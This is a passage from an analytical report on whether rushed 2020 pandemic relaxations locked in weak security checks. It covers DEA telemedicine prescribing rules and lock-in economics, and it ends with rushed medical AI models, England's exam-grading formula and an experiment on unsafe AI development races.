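The evidence on benefits is mostly about access. Khurana told Backus that patients in his practice missed in-person appointments twice as often as remote ones because of stigma, travel and the price of petrol. This is only weak evidence, because he gains from remote care and patients who choose video may differ from those who do not. A government survey found that 80% of office-based doctors used telemedicine in 2024, so ending remote prescribing would now disrupt ordinary clinics as well as online companies.

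DEA estimated that the waiver would save patients about $18.4 million in the first year, a figure it carried over from its 2025 proposal. That is a small amount for a measure that affects millions of prescriptions. Officials gave much more weight to the harm that ending the waiver abruptly might do to patients who depend on a drug.

Overdose deaths would be a better test. If remote prescribing keeps people on buprenorphine who would otherwise return to heroin or fentanyl, the waiver could save lives even if some of the drug is resold. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar patients treated remotely and in person, which is difficult because people who manage to attend a clinic every month may be at lower risk to begin with. DEA did not rely on such a comparison when it extended the waiver for the fourth time. It cited the number of prescriptions and Medicare visits, which measure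 how many people would have their care disrupted but not how many would be harmed or how much of the medicine ends up with someone else.

### The permanent rule of December 2026

DEA published its final rule on 2 December 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Doctors will need a special registration, on top of their ordinary one, to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never examined. There are two kinds of special registration because US law sorts controlled drugs into numbered schedules by their risk of abuse. Schedule II, which includes Adderall and the strongest prescription opioids, is the most tightly controlled group that doctors can prescribe.

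| | Waiver | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schedules III–V, such as Xanax, Ambien and buprenorphine | Any clinician with a DEA registration for the drug | Clinicians with a Telemedicine Prescribing Registration |
| Schedule II, such as Adderall | Any clinician with a DEA registration for the drug | Specialists with an Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration |
| Check of prescription databases | Not a condition of the waiver | Required |
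| Records of patients' identity documents | Not a condition of the waiver | Kept in the patient's chart from 2028 |
| Registration of telehealth companies | No | No |

The advanced registration is open to seven specialties: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants in psychiatry can qualify if they hold a certificate in the specialty or have an agreement with a registered doctor, according to *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026). Clinicians also need a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients, which costs $55 every three years. Clinicians who have already examined a patient in person need none of these registrations for that patient.

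The main new safeguard against diversion is a requirement that doctors check state prescription databases. Pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense to their state's database, so a doctor can see whether a patient is already getting the same drug from somebody else. DEA first proposed a nationwide check but dropped it as impracticable after reviewing the comments and state law. Under the final rule, doctors must check the databases of the patient's state, the doctor's state, every state that has a data-sharing agreement with either, and any other state where they have reason to think the patient could fill the prescription. A doctor in Nevada whose patient lives in Idaho and spends the winter in Arizona must check the databases of at least those three states.

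This should catch many patients who collect the same drug from several doctors. A determined patient could still fill prescriptions in a state the doctor has no reason to check. The search also relies on the patient's name, so someone using two identities could look like two patients with clean records. The duty to keep a copy of an identity document does not begin until January 2028, and it will help only to the extent that doctors can spot a forgery over video.

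DEA dropped several other parts of its January 2025 proposal. The proposal would have limited remote prescriptions to half of a doctor's Schedule II prescriptions and required doctor and patient to be in the same state for those drugs. Both limits would have prevented a doctor from running a nationwide, online-only practice that prescribes stimulants. ATA Action, the telehealth industry's lobbying group, welcomed their removal in *ATA ACTION APPLAUDS LANDMARK DEA FINAL RULE ESTABLISHING PERMANENT SPECIAL REGISTRATION* (Cardillo, 2026). It still objects to the exclusion of family doctors from Schedule II prescribing and to the open-ended database check. It also wanted guidance for pharmacists on which remote prescriptions to treat as suspicious, which DEA declined to give.

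DEA also abandoned, for now, its plan to register telehealth companies that act as intermediaries between doctors and patients. That plan came closest to addressing the problem at Done, where executives set the length of appointments, paid for speed and stopped clinicians from discharging patients. The final rule puts its duties on individual clinicians, and if one loses a registration, a company like Done can recruit another. Registering companies might have let DEA act against the business before a criminal trial. However, it would have meant more paperwork for honest firms, and prosecutors have shown that they can pursue executives without it.

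DEA (2026) said the rule would end the need for "recurring temporary extensions", but the waiver continues for everyone until the end of 15 August 2027. DEA expects to open applications for the new registrations around 15 June, which leaves clinicians two months to apply. Those who apply by the August deadline may keep prescribing while DEA considers their applications, so prescribing under emergency-era terms could continue past that date.

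This transition is better designed than the earlier deadlines because patients no longer have to find a new doctor. Most of the work falls on the clinician, who has to fill in a form, just as it fell on doctors who had to change video suppliers in 2023. Patients whose remote clinician cannot qualify, such as a family doctor who prescribes Adderall, will still have to find a new one in August.

Information about how well the rule works will arrive slowly. Pharmacies must start reporting special registration prescriptions to the DEA in January 2028. Clinicians' annual reports do not begin until 2032, nearly 12 years after the first waiver.

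## Was weak security locked in, or only remote access?

The US waiver for remote prescribing will have lasted more than seven years by August 2027, partly because ending it earlier would have separated patients from their doctors. DEA's final rule keeps remote prescribing but adds checks that the waiver lacked, so the weak security was not locked in even though patients and doctors had come to depend on remote appointments. The same distinction matters for the other measures of 2020, because people can depend on doing something remotely without depending on the particular check behind it.

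Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about when an early choice becomes hard to reverse. Their theories suggest which parts of a rushed system should be hardest to repair.

### How an early lead can decide the outcome

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People choose between them one by one, in an unpredictable order, and keep what they choose. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

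Suppose the first group values A at 10 and B at 8, while the second group values A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. At the start, everyone follows their own preference. But if 21 people have chosen A and nobody has chosen B, the next person who prefers B gets 8 + (21 × 0.1) = 10.1 from A and only 10 from B. That person chooses A too, which increases its lead. Once either technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, everyone picks it. This threshold is the strength of people's preference (2) divided by the value each adopter adds (0.1).

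Without an emergency, the lead would go up and down like the score in a coin-tossing game. Each technology would have an even chance of winning, and one of them would get 21 ahead after an average of 441 choices (21 × 21). If an emergency sends the first 21 people to A, A wins immediately, even if the emergency ends the next day. If it sends only ten people to A, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 74% (31 out of 42), because A then needs to gain 11 more and B needs to gain 31.

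Reversing the outcome also gets harder over time. When A is 21 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 would persuade the next person who prefers B to choose B, but when A is 121 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little to shift a market once it has locked in, and that the winner need not be the better technology.

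Railways show how a crisis can settle a standard. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, explains that a track gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting railways use it. American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, attributes the spread of a single gauge largely to the Union's victory. For most of the railways, sharing a gauge with their neighbours probably mattered more than having the best one.

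Under the pandemic rules, A could stand for signing by video and B for signing in person. Remote signing becomes more useful as more lenders and county offices accept it, so the model offers a plausible reason why remote access might persist, but a weaker one for weak security. Arthur assumed that each person's version of a technology never changes after they choose it, so later improvements help only later adopters. But if a supplier can update everyone's software, or a legislature can tighten a rule for everyone, people can keep using A while it becomes safer.

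Arthur also noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of wider adoption level off. This seems to have happened with property sales. Title insurers estimated that only about a tenth of US closings in 2022 were fully or partly digital, so the 2020 emergency did not push the market past a tipping point.

### What the typewriter keyboard adds

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. The gun maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were already developing designs that avoided jamming.

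Then typists learned to type by touch, using a method based on Remington's layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout most employers had. Between 1895 and 1905, even the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

David identified three conditions behind this. The typist's skill and the machine had to match, the cost per user fell as more people adopted the same layout, and typists could not easily undo their training. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists.

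Some parts of a remote identity system are also easier to change than others. A supplier can replace the face-checking software, but rechecking customers who were already approved takes staff time and annoys people who did nothing wrong. David's argument suggests that approvals made with weak software should remain in place after the software is replaced.

### The case that harmful lock-in is rare

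The typewriter story may not be an example of a bad outcome. David relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on a rival layout, Dvorak, paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse. Kay (2013) went further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, arguing that QWERTY and its European variants met their users' needs efficiently.

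In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis asked when an early choice does harm. Many lasting choices are harmless, such as which side someone parts their hair on. Others turn out to be mistakes, but nobody could have known that at the time. They argued that a lasting choice challenges ordinary economics only if people made a mistake they could have avoided, or leave one in place that would be worth correcting.

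They thought such cases were rare because somebody can usually profit from correcting the mistake. In an example from Arthur, the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes the better choice for everyone once more than 30 people use it. If adopters choose one by one without looking ahead, they all choose A. But if a company owns B, it can pay the first few adopters slightly more than 6 each to choose it and earn the money back from later customers.

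Even a large early lead can be lost, as happened with video recorders. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had almost no competition in the US for nearly two years. Its first cassettes held only an hour of recording. The rival VHS format used a bigger cassette. RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in the summer of 1977, and VHS began to outsell Betamax within months.

Competition is a weaker remedy for poor security than for short tapes, though. Buyers could easily see how long a tape lasted, but a bank's customers cannot see how often its video check lets impostors through, and the victim may not even be a customer.

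The cost of switching is another difficulty. In an article on FindLaw, Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the term lock-in for cases where people know of a better alternative and switching to it would not cost much. If switching costs more than it is worth, they see no error in staying put. This definition seems to exclude the cases that worry security experts, where a weak check survives because replacing it is expensive.

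The disagreement largely disappears if one asks who bears the fraud losses. Suppose a better check would cost a bank €20 per customer and prevent €30 of fraud, of which the bank bears €5 and the victims €25. The bank would lose €15 per customer by switching, so it won't, although the bank and the victims together would gain €10. If a regulator could order the switch at little cost, doing so would correct a real mistake, even by Liebowitz and Margolis's strict standard.

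In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that the theory's policy implications were subtler than his critics assumed. He also suggested that economists were themselves stuck with old habits of thought. Each case still requires checking whether a better option existed and what it would have cost.

### How Zoom repaired its software

Zoom, the video-meeting company, had a much easier security problem to fix in 2020 than any government did. Its daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to more than 200 million in March 2020, according to its chief executive, Eric Yuan. Strangers soon began breaking into school lessons and meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice that became known as Zoombombing. On 3 April the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab reported that Zoom's encryption was weaker than advertised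 and used a method that can leave patterns in the data visible.

Yuan had already frozen new features for 90 days so that engineers could concentrate on security and privacy. From 5 April Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free accounts. It released a version with stronger encryption at the end of the month, and from 30 May it required users of older versions to update before joining a meeting. The worst problems had lasted about two months.

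Arthur's assumption that an adopter's version never changes was false here. Zoom owned the software and could update everyone's copy with almost no effort from users. It also had strong reasons to act, because the break-ins were embarrassing and customers could move to Microsoft or Google. Mass adoption made the repair more urgent but not much harder.

Zoom was slower to fix a weakness that users could not see. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, alleged in November 2020 that Zoom had claimed since at least 2016 to offer end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants hold the keys. But Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to meetings. It introduced real end-to-end encryption in October 2020, but users had to switch it on. The weakness was older than the pandemic, and the update could not protect earlier conversations.

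### Why public rules may be harder to correct

No company owns a law the way Zoom owns its software, a difference the political scientist Paul Pierson used to answer Liebowitz and Margolis. Investors can profit by backing a better product, but nobody can buy a bad regulation and sell an improved one. An agency also has no competitor to take its customers if its rule works badly.

Politicians have their own reasons to leave policies alone. Changing a policy usually costs money and loses votes straight away, while the benefits may arrive under a different government. Legislators also deliberately make many rules hard to overturn, because they expect their opponents to win power one day.

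Policies also create supporters, because people and organisations that learn a new procedure, buy equipment for it or build businesses around it lose something if it ends. Pierson's argument implies that a relaxed rule will last if well-organised groups have come to depend on it, whether or not it is secure. Telehealth companies are one such group, since some had built their business on patients they had never examined.

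But resistance to change can also protect older safeguards. HIPAA's privacy requirements for video suppliers were easy to restore in 2023 because they had remained law. When a relaxation only suspends a rule, officials can return to the old system by doing nothing, while people who want to keep the relaxation have to win a vote or persuade an agency to write a new rule.

### Do end dates end anything?

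Most of the 2020 relaxations had a sunset clause or depended on a temporary emergency declaration. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation*, found that most of the temporary Israeli laws he studied expired, contrary to the common suspicion that governments always renew such measures. Temporary laws had grown from 3.49% of all legislation in the first Israeli parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. This is one country's record, and a parliament can also let a temporary law expire because it has passed a permanent one.

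The evidence from American states is less encouraging. Many states use sunset reviews, in which legislators periodically decide whether an agency or law should continue. The Mercatus Center found that legislators in several states kept most of the statutes and agencies they reviewed. These were usually established bodies with staff and clients, which may be much harder to end than a temporary exception.

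Quandt concluded in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* that sunset clauses work best when people believe the measure might really end and when renewing it takes a deliberate decision, and that otherwise the dates become symbolic. According to the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, the underlying study compared US states from 1963 to 2022. Quandt is the institute's chief economist, and the institute campaigns on such policies, so it has an interest in the answer. The study measured economic effects, not how many measures ended.

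Legal scholars disagree about whether temporary laws are a good idea. Gersen, who examined US measures adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, recommended them as the normal approach in certain fields. Kysar (2011) argued for a presumption against them. She thought that legislators usually cannot choose a sensible expiry date, and that repeated renewals make planning harder for everyone and give interest groups more chances to extract favours.

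The 2020 cases support parts of both arguments. British ministers had to decide whether to renew video witnessing of wills, and they renewed it once and then let it lapse. DEA's deadlines for remote prescribing were much less credible, because everyone could see how many patients would lose treatment and DEA had no replacement ready. The repeated extensions also made planning harder for clinics and patients, as Kysar would have expected.

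### What happened to the other pandemic waivers

Nobody appears to have published the share of pandemic rule waivers that became permanent. The federal Office of Management and Budget counted about 600 temporary deregulatory or administrative actions, according to Brookings' *Emergency rulemaking in response to COVID-19*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* puts the number of loosened rules at more than 800, including state and local ones, and says nobody had comprehensively counted which ones had returned. The institute is a free-market group that wanted many of the old rules permanently removed.

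The best available figure is a forecast from Podulka and Blum (2020), who counted 212 changes to Medicare policy between 1 January and 24 July 2020. They reported that officials had set up 203 of them, or 96%, in a way that would probably lead to their expiry. About two-thirds relied on a power to waive health-care requirements during emergencies. The repeated extensions of Medicare's video payments show that such forecasts can be unreliable for popular measures, but this one does suggest that expiry was the normal plan.

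The Competitive Enterprise Institute found that rules came back mainly where the relaxation depended on an emergency order. For example, airline passengers could carry a 12-ounce bottle of hand sanitiser until the federal health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. Doctors also lost much of their freedom to treat patients in other states by video, so some patients now drive across a state line and take their video calls in a car park.

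Takeaway alcohol did better. By mid-2024, 29 states and the District of Columbia had permanently allowed restaurants to sell it, and five more allowed it temporarily. Colorado gave its measure a separate expiry date in 2025. That gave legislators time to see that customers liked it, and they made it permanent in May 2024. Pennsylvania let its version end in 2021 under pressure from alcohol distributors, then allowed some takeaway drinks again in 2024.

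The institute concluded that whether a relaxation lasts depends on its legal form. Legal form is only part of the explanation, because restaurants also had a strong commercial interest in selling takeaway drinks, while passengers with hand sanitiser had no comparable lobby. The prescribing waiver also depended on the emergency, but it survived because the DEA and the health department found another exception in the 2008 Act.

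The institute also wants agencies to take public comments before they restore any rule they have waived. This might remove some pointless rules, but it would make weak emergency measures harder to end. Under this proposal, the health department would have needed a new rulemaking to bring back its privacy penalties, and doctors could have kept using unsuitable apps in the meantime.

Governments also missed chances to learn which relaxations worked. GAO surveyed 24 major federal agencies in October 2021 for *Agencies Increased Use of Some Regulatory Flexibilities* (2022), and 23 had relaxed rules because of the pandemic. Fifteen had assessed at least one of their relaxations, and ten had used an assessment to make a decision. Officials at several agencies gave reasons for not assessing others, including that the measures were supposed to be temporary. An agency that skips the assessment will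 have little evidence if somebody later asks it to extend the measure.

### Three readings of the 2020 record

There are three ways to interpret the cases in this record. The rush may have locked in weak security. It may have locked in only remote access, with officials fixing the security late. Or the crisis may mainly have exposed weaknesses that already existed.

The table compares the features the theories suggest should matter. A credible end date makes a relaxation easier to end, and an old channel that stays open gives people an alternative. A relaxation is harder to end when the people who benefit from it are organised. Visible harm creates pressure to fix the weakness. Re-verification shows whether anyone rechecked the people approved under the weaker check.

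| Case | End date | Old channel kept open | Organised beneficiaries | Visible harm | Re-verification of earlier cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment aid on claimants' own word | Yes, but Congress extended it | None existed for most freelancers | Few for the weak check; vendors sold stricter ones | Large, within months | Patchy | Proof of work required from December 2020; programme over |
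| Video notarisation, US states | Yes, for most emergency orders | Yes | Title insurers and mortgage lenders | Unclear | No general programme | Permanent online laws, mostly with stricter checks |
| Video witnessing of wills, England and Wales | Yes, extended once | Yes | Few | None yet | Voluntary | Ended January 2024 |
| Remote inspection of work documents | Yes, renewed until July 2023 | Yes | Employers | Unclear | Compulsory, but hard to audit | Permanent video option with extra checks |
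| Ordinary video apps for doctors | Yes, tied to the emergency | Yes | Doctors, who could switch cheaply | Not measured | None | Penalties back in August 2023 |
| Remote prescribing of controlled drugs | Moved repeatedly, now August 2027 | Yes, but far away for some patients | Telehealth firms, clinicians, patients | Yes, at Done Global | No general programme | Permanent registrations with database checks |
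| Medicare payment for home video visits | Moved repeatedly, now December 2027 | Yes | Clinicians and patients | Not a security check | Not needed | Still temporary |
| German video checks for health records | None | Chip card, which few people used | Not clear | Hackers' demonstration in 2022 | Unresolved in 2022 | Banned in August 2022 |
| German video checks in banking | None | Chip card, which few people used | Banks | The same demonstration | Gradual, by risk | Still allowed; EU rules tighten from July 2027 |
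| Zoom's meeting software | None | Phone and rival apps | Zoom and its users | Intruders, within weeks | Forced software update | Main faults repaired in about two months |

End dates explain little about which measures lasted, since nearly all of the government measures from 2020 had them. Whether a measure had organised beneficiaries matters more. Notaries, employers and telehealth firms got permanent remote options, while video wills, which had few committed supporters, ended. Weak security seems to have been fixed faster where the harm was visible. Zoom fixed its main problems in about two months, and Congress asked unemployment claimants for proof of work after nine months. DHS took 40 months to replace remote inspection of work documents, and DEA's waiver will have lasted more than seven years.

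These patterns come from only ten cases, which are not a random sample. Controversial measures attract more attention than ones that quietly lapsed, so the table probably exaggerates how often emergency rules last.

### Remote access that stayed, with later repairs

Checks of work documents are the clearest example of remote access surviving while officials improved the security. DHS let employers keep checking documents remotely, but only if they used E-Verify and a live video call.

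Video notarisation also fits, although Arizona had strict online rules from April 2020. It is less clear that the emergency changed the final result, because states were already passing online notarisation laws and others would probably have followed more slowly. Under Arthur's model, this counts as lock-in only if a different start could have led to a different result.

Remote prescribing came closest to locking officials in, because clinics kept accepting new patients. DEA's plan to close the waiver to new patients first, which it dropped in October 2023, would have eased the problem.

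Suppose clinics have 10,000 remote patients, and each month a tenth of them stop treatment or see their doctor in person. If clinics also accept 1,000 new patients a month, the total stays at 10,000 while the waiver lasts. If they accept nobody new, only about 2,800 remain after a year (10,000 × 0.9^12). The agency would then have far fewer people to help when it ended the waiver, but patients who needed a new remote doctor that year would not get one.

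Patients' dependence explains why DEA couldn't easily restore the examination, but not why the waiver had so few other safeguards. A doctor can check a prescription database without the patient travelling, and DEA had already written such a check into its rule for veterans in January 2025. The first extension treated new and existing patients differently, so DEA could apparently attach conditions to a temporary measure. Drafting them would have taken time, and some doctors would have objected to the extra work, but patients would probably have kept their treatment.

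Organised beneficiaries may also have weakened the eventual repair. The final rule omits the cap on remote stimulant prescriptions and the registration of telehealth companies, and the industry's lobbying group welcomed the end of the cap. This does not prove that lobbying changed DEA's decision, since the agency also had practical reasons and thousands of comments from patients and doctors. Still, Pierson's theory would predict this result, because supporters who cannot be ignored when an agency wants to end a relaxation can also argue for weaker conditions when it becomes permanent.

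### Weaknesses that were already there

Unemployment fraud mostly fits the third reading. The emergency made fraud easier, but the system was already weak. Congress ended the special programme, so its loose rules were not locked in, but some of the older problems remain.

Some permanent notary laws still allow security questions drawn from credit records, another old weakness. Replacing the questions would not take remote signing away from anyone, so the difficulty of switching is a poor explanation for why they remain. In Virginia, the study's advisers thought the questions were useful.

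German banking comes closest to showing that weak security was locked in. Few firms had a reason to demand the identity card's online function when hardly anyone used it, and few people had a reason to learn it while video calls worked. This resembles David's typists and employers, although the problem began years before the pandemic. Gematik quickly banned video identification in the health network, which shows that the same check can be easy to remove in one place and hard in another, depending on who controls it and who bears the cost.

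### What stayed weak longest

Officials eventually changed most of the weak procedures, but they rarely rechecked everyone who had passed through them. For example, they did not recheck all old unemployment claims in some states, or all customers whom German banks had verified by video. DHS did order employers to re-inspect documents, but it has no easy way to confirm that they did.

David's account of the keyboard helps explain this. Officials can write a stricter procedure once and apply it to every new applicant, but they have to deal with past approvals one by one. Some people, such as those who made video wills and have since died, cannot repeat the process at all.

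How hard it is to re-verify people also depends on what the agency or employer recorded at the time. If a state kept bank account numbers and addresses, it could begin with claims that had an account or address in common. If an employer kept only a ticked box showing that somebody had looked at a passport, it would have to ask to see the passport again. An agency that has to relax a check in an emergency can therefore make later repair much easier by recording who passed the weaker version and what evidence they gave.

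## What happens to safeguards when AI is deployed in a hurry?

In 2020, AI developers faced the same pressure as the officials who were relaxing identity checks. Laboratory tests were scarce and wards were filling up, so software that could spot COVID-19 on a chest scan, or predict which patients would get worse, seemed likely to save lives. Today's AI companies face a different pressure, the fear that a rival will release a better model first. The emergency is fairly well documented, but the evidence on competition is newer and weaker, and much of it comes from documents the companies wrote themselves.

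### Models built for COVID-19

Researchers published COVID-19 prediction models very quickly. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 66 models from studies available by 7 April 2020. Forty-seven diagnosed the disease, 16 predicted how ill a patient would become, and three estimated the risk to people in the general population. The reviewers rated all 66 at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

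Many of the models had excellent reported results. Developers often report the C index, which for a diagnostic model is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives a C index of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Some diagnostic models scored above 0.99, but often on very little data. One team built a model of severe illness in children from 105 patients, only eight of whom had been severely ill, then tested it on the same 105 children and reported a perfect result.

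Many developers of models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays took all their COVID-19 images from one source and all their other images from another, according to *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Any consistent difference in how the two sources made their images then predicted the disease perfectly, so a model could score well without learning anything about lungs. Its accuracy would fall at a hospital that took images differently, but its good scores made this fault harder to see.

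By its fourth update, the same review listed 784 candidate models. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* reports an attempt to test such models on patients in low- and middle-income countries. Of the 144 models that predicted death or intensive care admission, the researchers excluded 35 for serious bias, 94 because the hospitals' data lacked the measurements the models needed, and 11 because nobody had described the model fully enough to run it, which left four.

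The imaging models did no better. *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* reports that Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies in 2021 and found none robust enough for routine clinical practice. Later models improved. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, a 2024 comparison across several centres, the models performed about as well as radiologists but worse than the standard laboratory test.

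Few of these models seem to have reached patients. Luccioni, Bullock and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations, Good Practices, Risks and Pitfalls in Developing AI Solutions Against COVID-19*, knew of some imaging tools that hospitals had approved to help sort patients or assist radiologists, but most of the imaging papers they read had no plan for clinical use. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2020), in *The Challenges of Deploying Artificial Intelligence Models in a Rapidly Evolving Pandemic*, were surprised by how little AI had affected the management of the disease. They wrote that urgency "must not override the stringent requirements for clinical deployment".

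The rush damaged the research much more than patient care. Governments had suspended the rules on notaries and prescriptions, but nobody had told doctors to lower their standard of evidence, and they could ignore models they did not trust. The harm was mostly wasted effort, which was considerable because researchers wrote more than 1,000 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

### A risk score that hospitals already had

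Doctors had less protection from software that was already running. Epic, which supplies electronic patient records to many American hospitals, offered a Deterioration Index that updates its estimate of how likely a patient is to get worse every 15 minutes. At least 100 hospital systems have used it, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. In April 2020 the health news site STAT reported that dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients while many were still trying to find out whether it worked for those patients.

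A hospital that wanted a new model had to obtain it, connect it to its records and persuade its doctors to use it, whereas the index was already on the screen and staff only had to look at it. No step required anyone to ask whether a score developed before the pandemic still meant the same thing for a new disease.

The index worked about as well for COVID-19 patients as for other patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled seven studies covering about 543,000 hospital stays and found that the index scored 0.79 on a scale equivalent to the C index, close to the 0.80 that Epic had reported. One 2021 study of COVID-19 patients also found 0.79, though the reviewers warn that studying only those patients could have biased the result.

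An index with a respectable score of this kind can still miss many patients or raise many false alerts. At the alert level used in that 2021 study, the index caught 39% of the patients who deteriorated, and 74% of its alerts were correct. In a later study of general patients, the index was set to a lower alert level and caught half of those who deteriorated, but only 6% of its alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts differed partly because deterioration was much more common among the COVID-19 patients. A nurse who has learned to distrust the alerts on an ordinary ward could therefore wrongly ignore them on a COVID-19 ward.

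Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, checked more than 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when they judged each prediction separately but poorly when they judged each hospital stay as a whole. It also did worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Hospitals took a risk by using the index before they knew how well it worked. It turned out to work tolerably, but none of these studies measured whether using it in 2020 saved lives or led to deaths.

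### England's exam grades

The English exam-grading algorithm failed more publicly. After the government cancelled the summer exams of 2020, teachers submitted the grade they expected for each student and ranked the students within each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that teachers would be generous, so it built a formula that mostly ignored the expected grades. The formula gave each school a spread of grades based on its results in previous years, adjusted for the current students' earlier exam results, and assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

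This was a statistical formula, not machine learning, but it made automated decisions about hundreds of thousands of people. Its design had a predictable flaw: a brilliant student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could get a lower grade because of earlier students' results. The formula also gave teachers' grades more weight in very small classes, where past results were a poor guide. Private schools had more small classes, so they gained more.

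Ofqual had months to find these problems and tested the formula on earlier years, but the formula got less outside scrutiny than it could have. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts in April. It said that Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that would have restricted what they could say afterwards, and the society declined.

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The formula had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Students protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula and gave each student the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

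The algorithm was withdrawn after four days because everyone it harmed found out on the same morning and could compare the result with what their teacher had expected, and because a replacement was ready. A COVID-19 patient whose risk score was too low had none of these advantages. But the reversal came after universities had allocated places, and it raised the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades from about a quarter to well over a third. Ofqual did not bring grading back to its pre-pandemic standard until 2023.

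### An experiment on racing

The 2020 emergency was temporary, but companies always face competition. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks over the following five years. Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems had one of the two highest average severity scores, 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations carried on as they were. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also $100 billion in financial losses, a far lower threshold. With practical precautions the estimate fell below 10%, so the experts apparently thought competition more manageable than risks such as AI-enabled weapons. These estimates are opinions, and people outside the field might judge the chances differently.

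Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tried to observe the behaviour directly. They paired people recruited online, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time. Safe development moved a player one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine.

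Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize. A setback could wipe out a winner's earnings. Its probability rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losing players faced no setback.

The rules strongly reward a small amount of unsafe play, as the expected winnings for one player in a nine-round race show.

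| Play over nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A single unsafe round breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, with a setback risk of at most 10% (90% ÷ 9). But if both players think this way and keep playing unsafe, they end up much worse off at the two higher risk levels. At the lowest level, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so playing unsafe there is hardly a mistake.

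Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. They later added a group with a 10% maximum risk, and those players chose unsafe development somewhat more often than the others.

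The results the paper emphasises come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns after seeing the data. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 of the 471 people recruited. The clearest pattern was that players tended to follow their rival. When the race was about level and a player had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. A player who otherwise had an even chance of choosing unsafe development would then choose it about 65% of the time.

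Even this result depends on the method. The registered analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game. In that analysis, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from two players who would have been reckless anyway.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players played safe, those who had fallen behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was barely significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had been unsafe and the rival safe, the relationship reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to stay unsafe. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development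 is therefore mixed.

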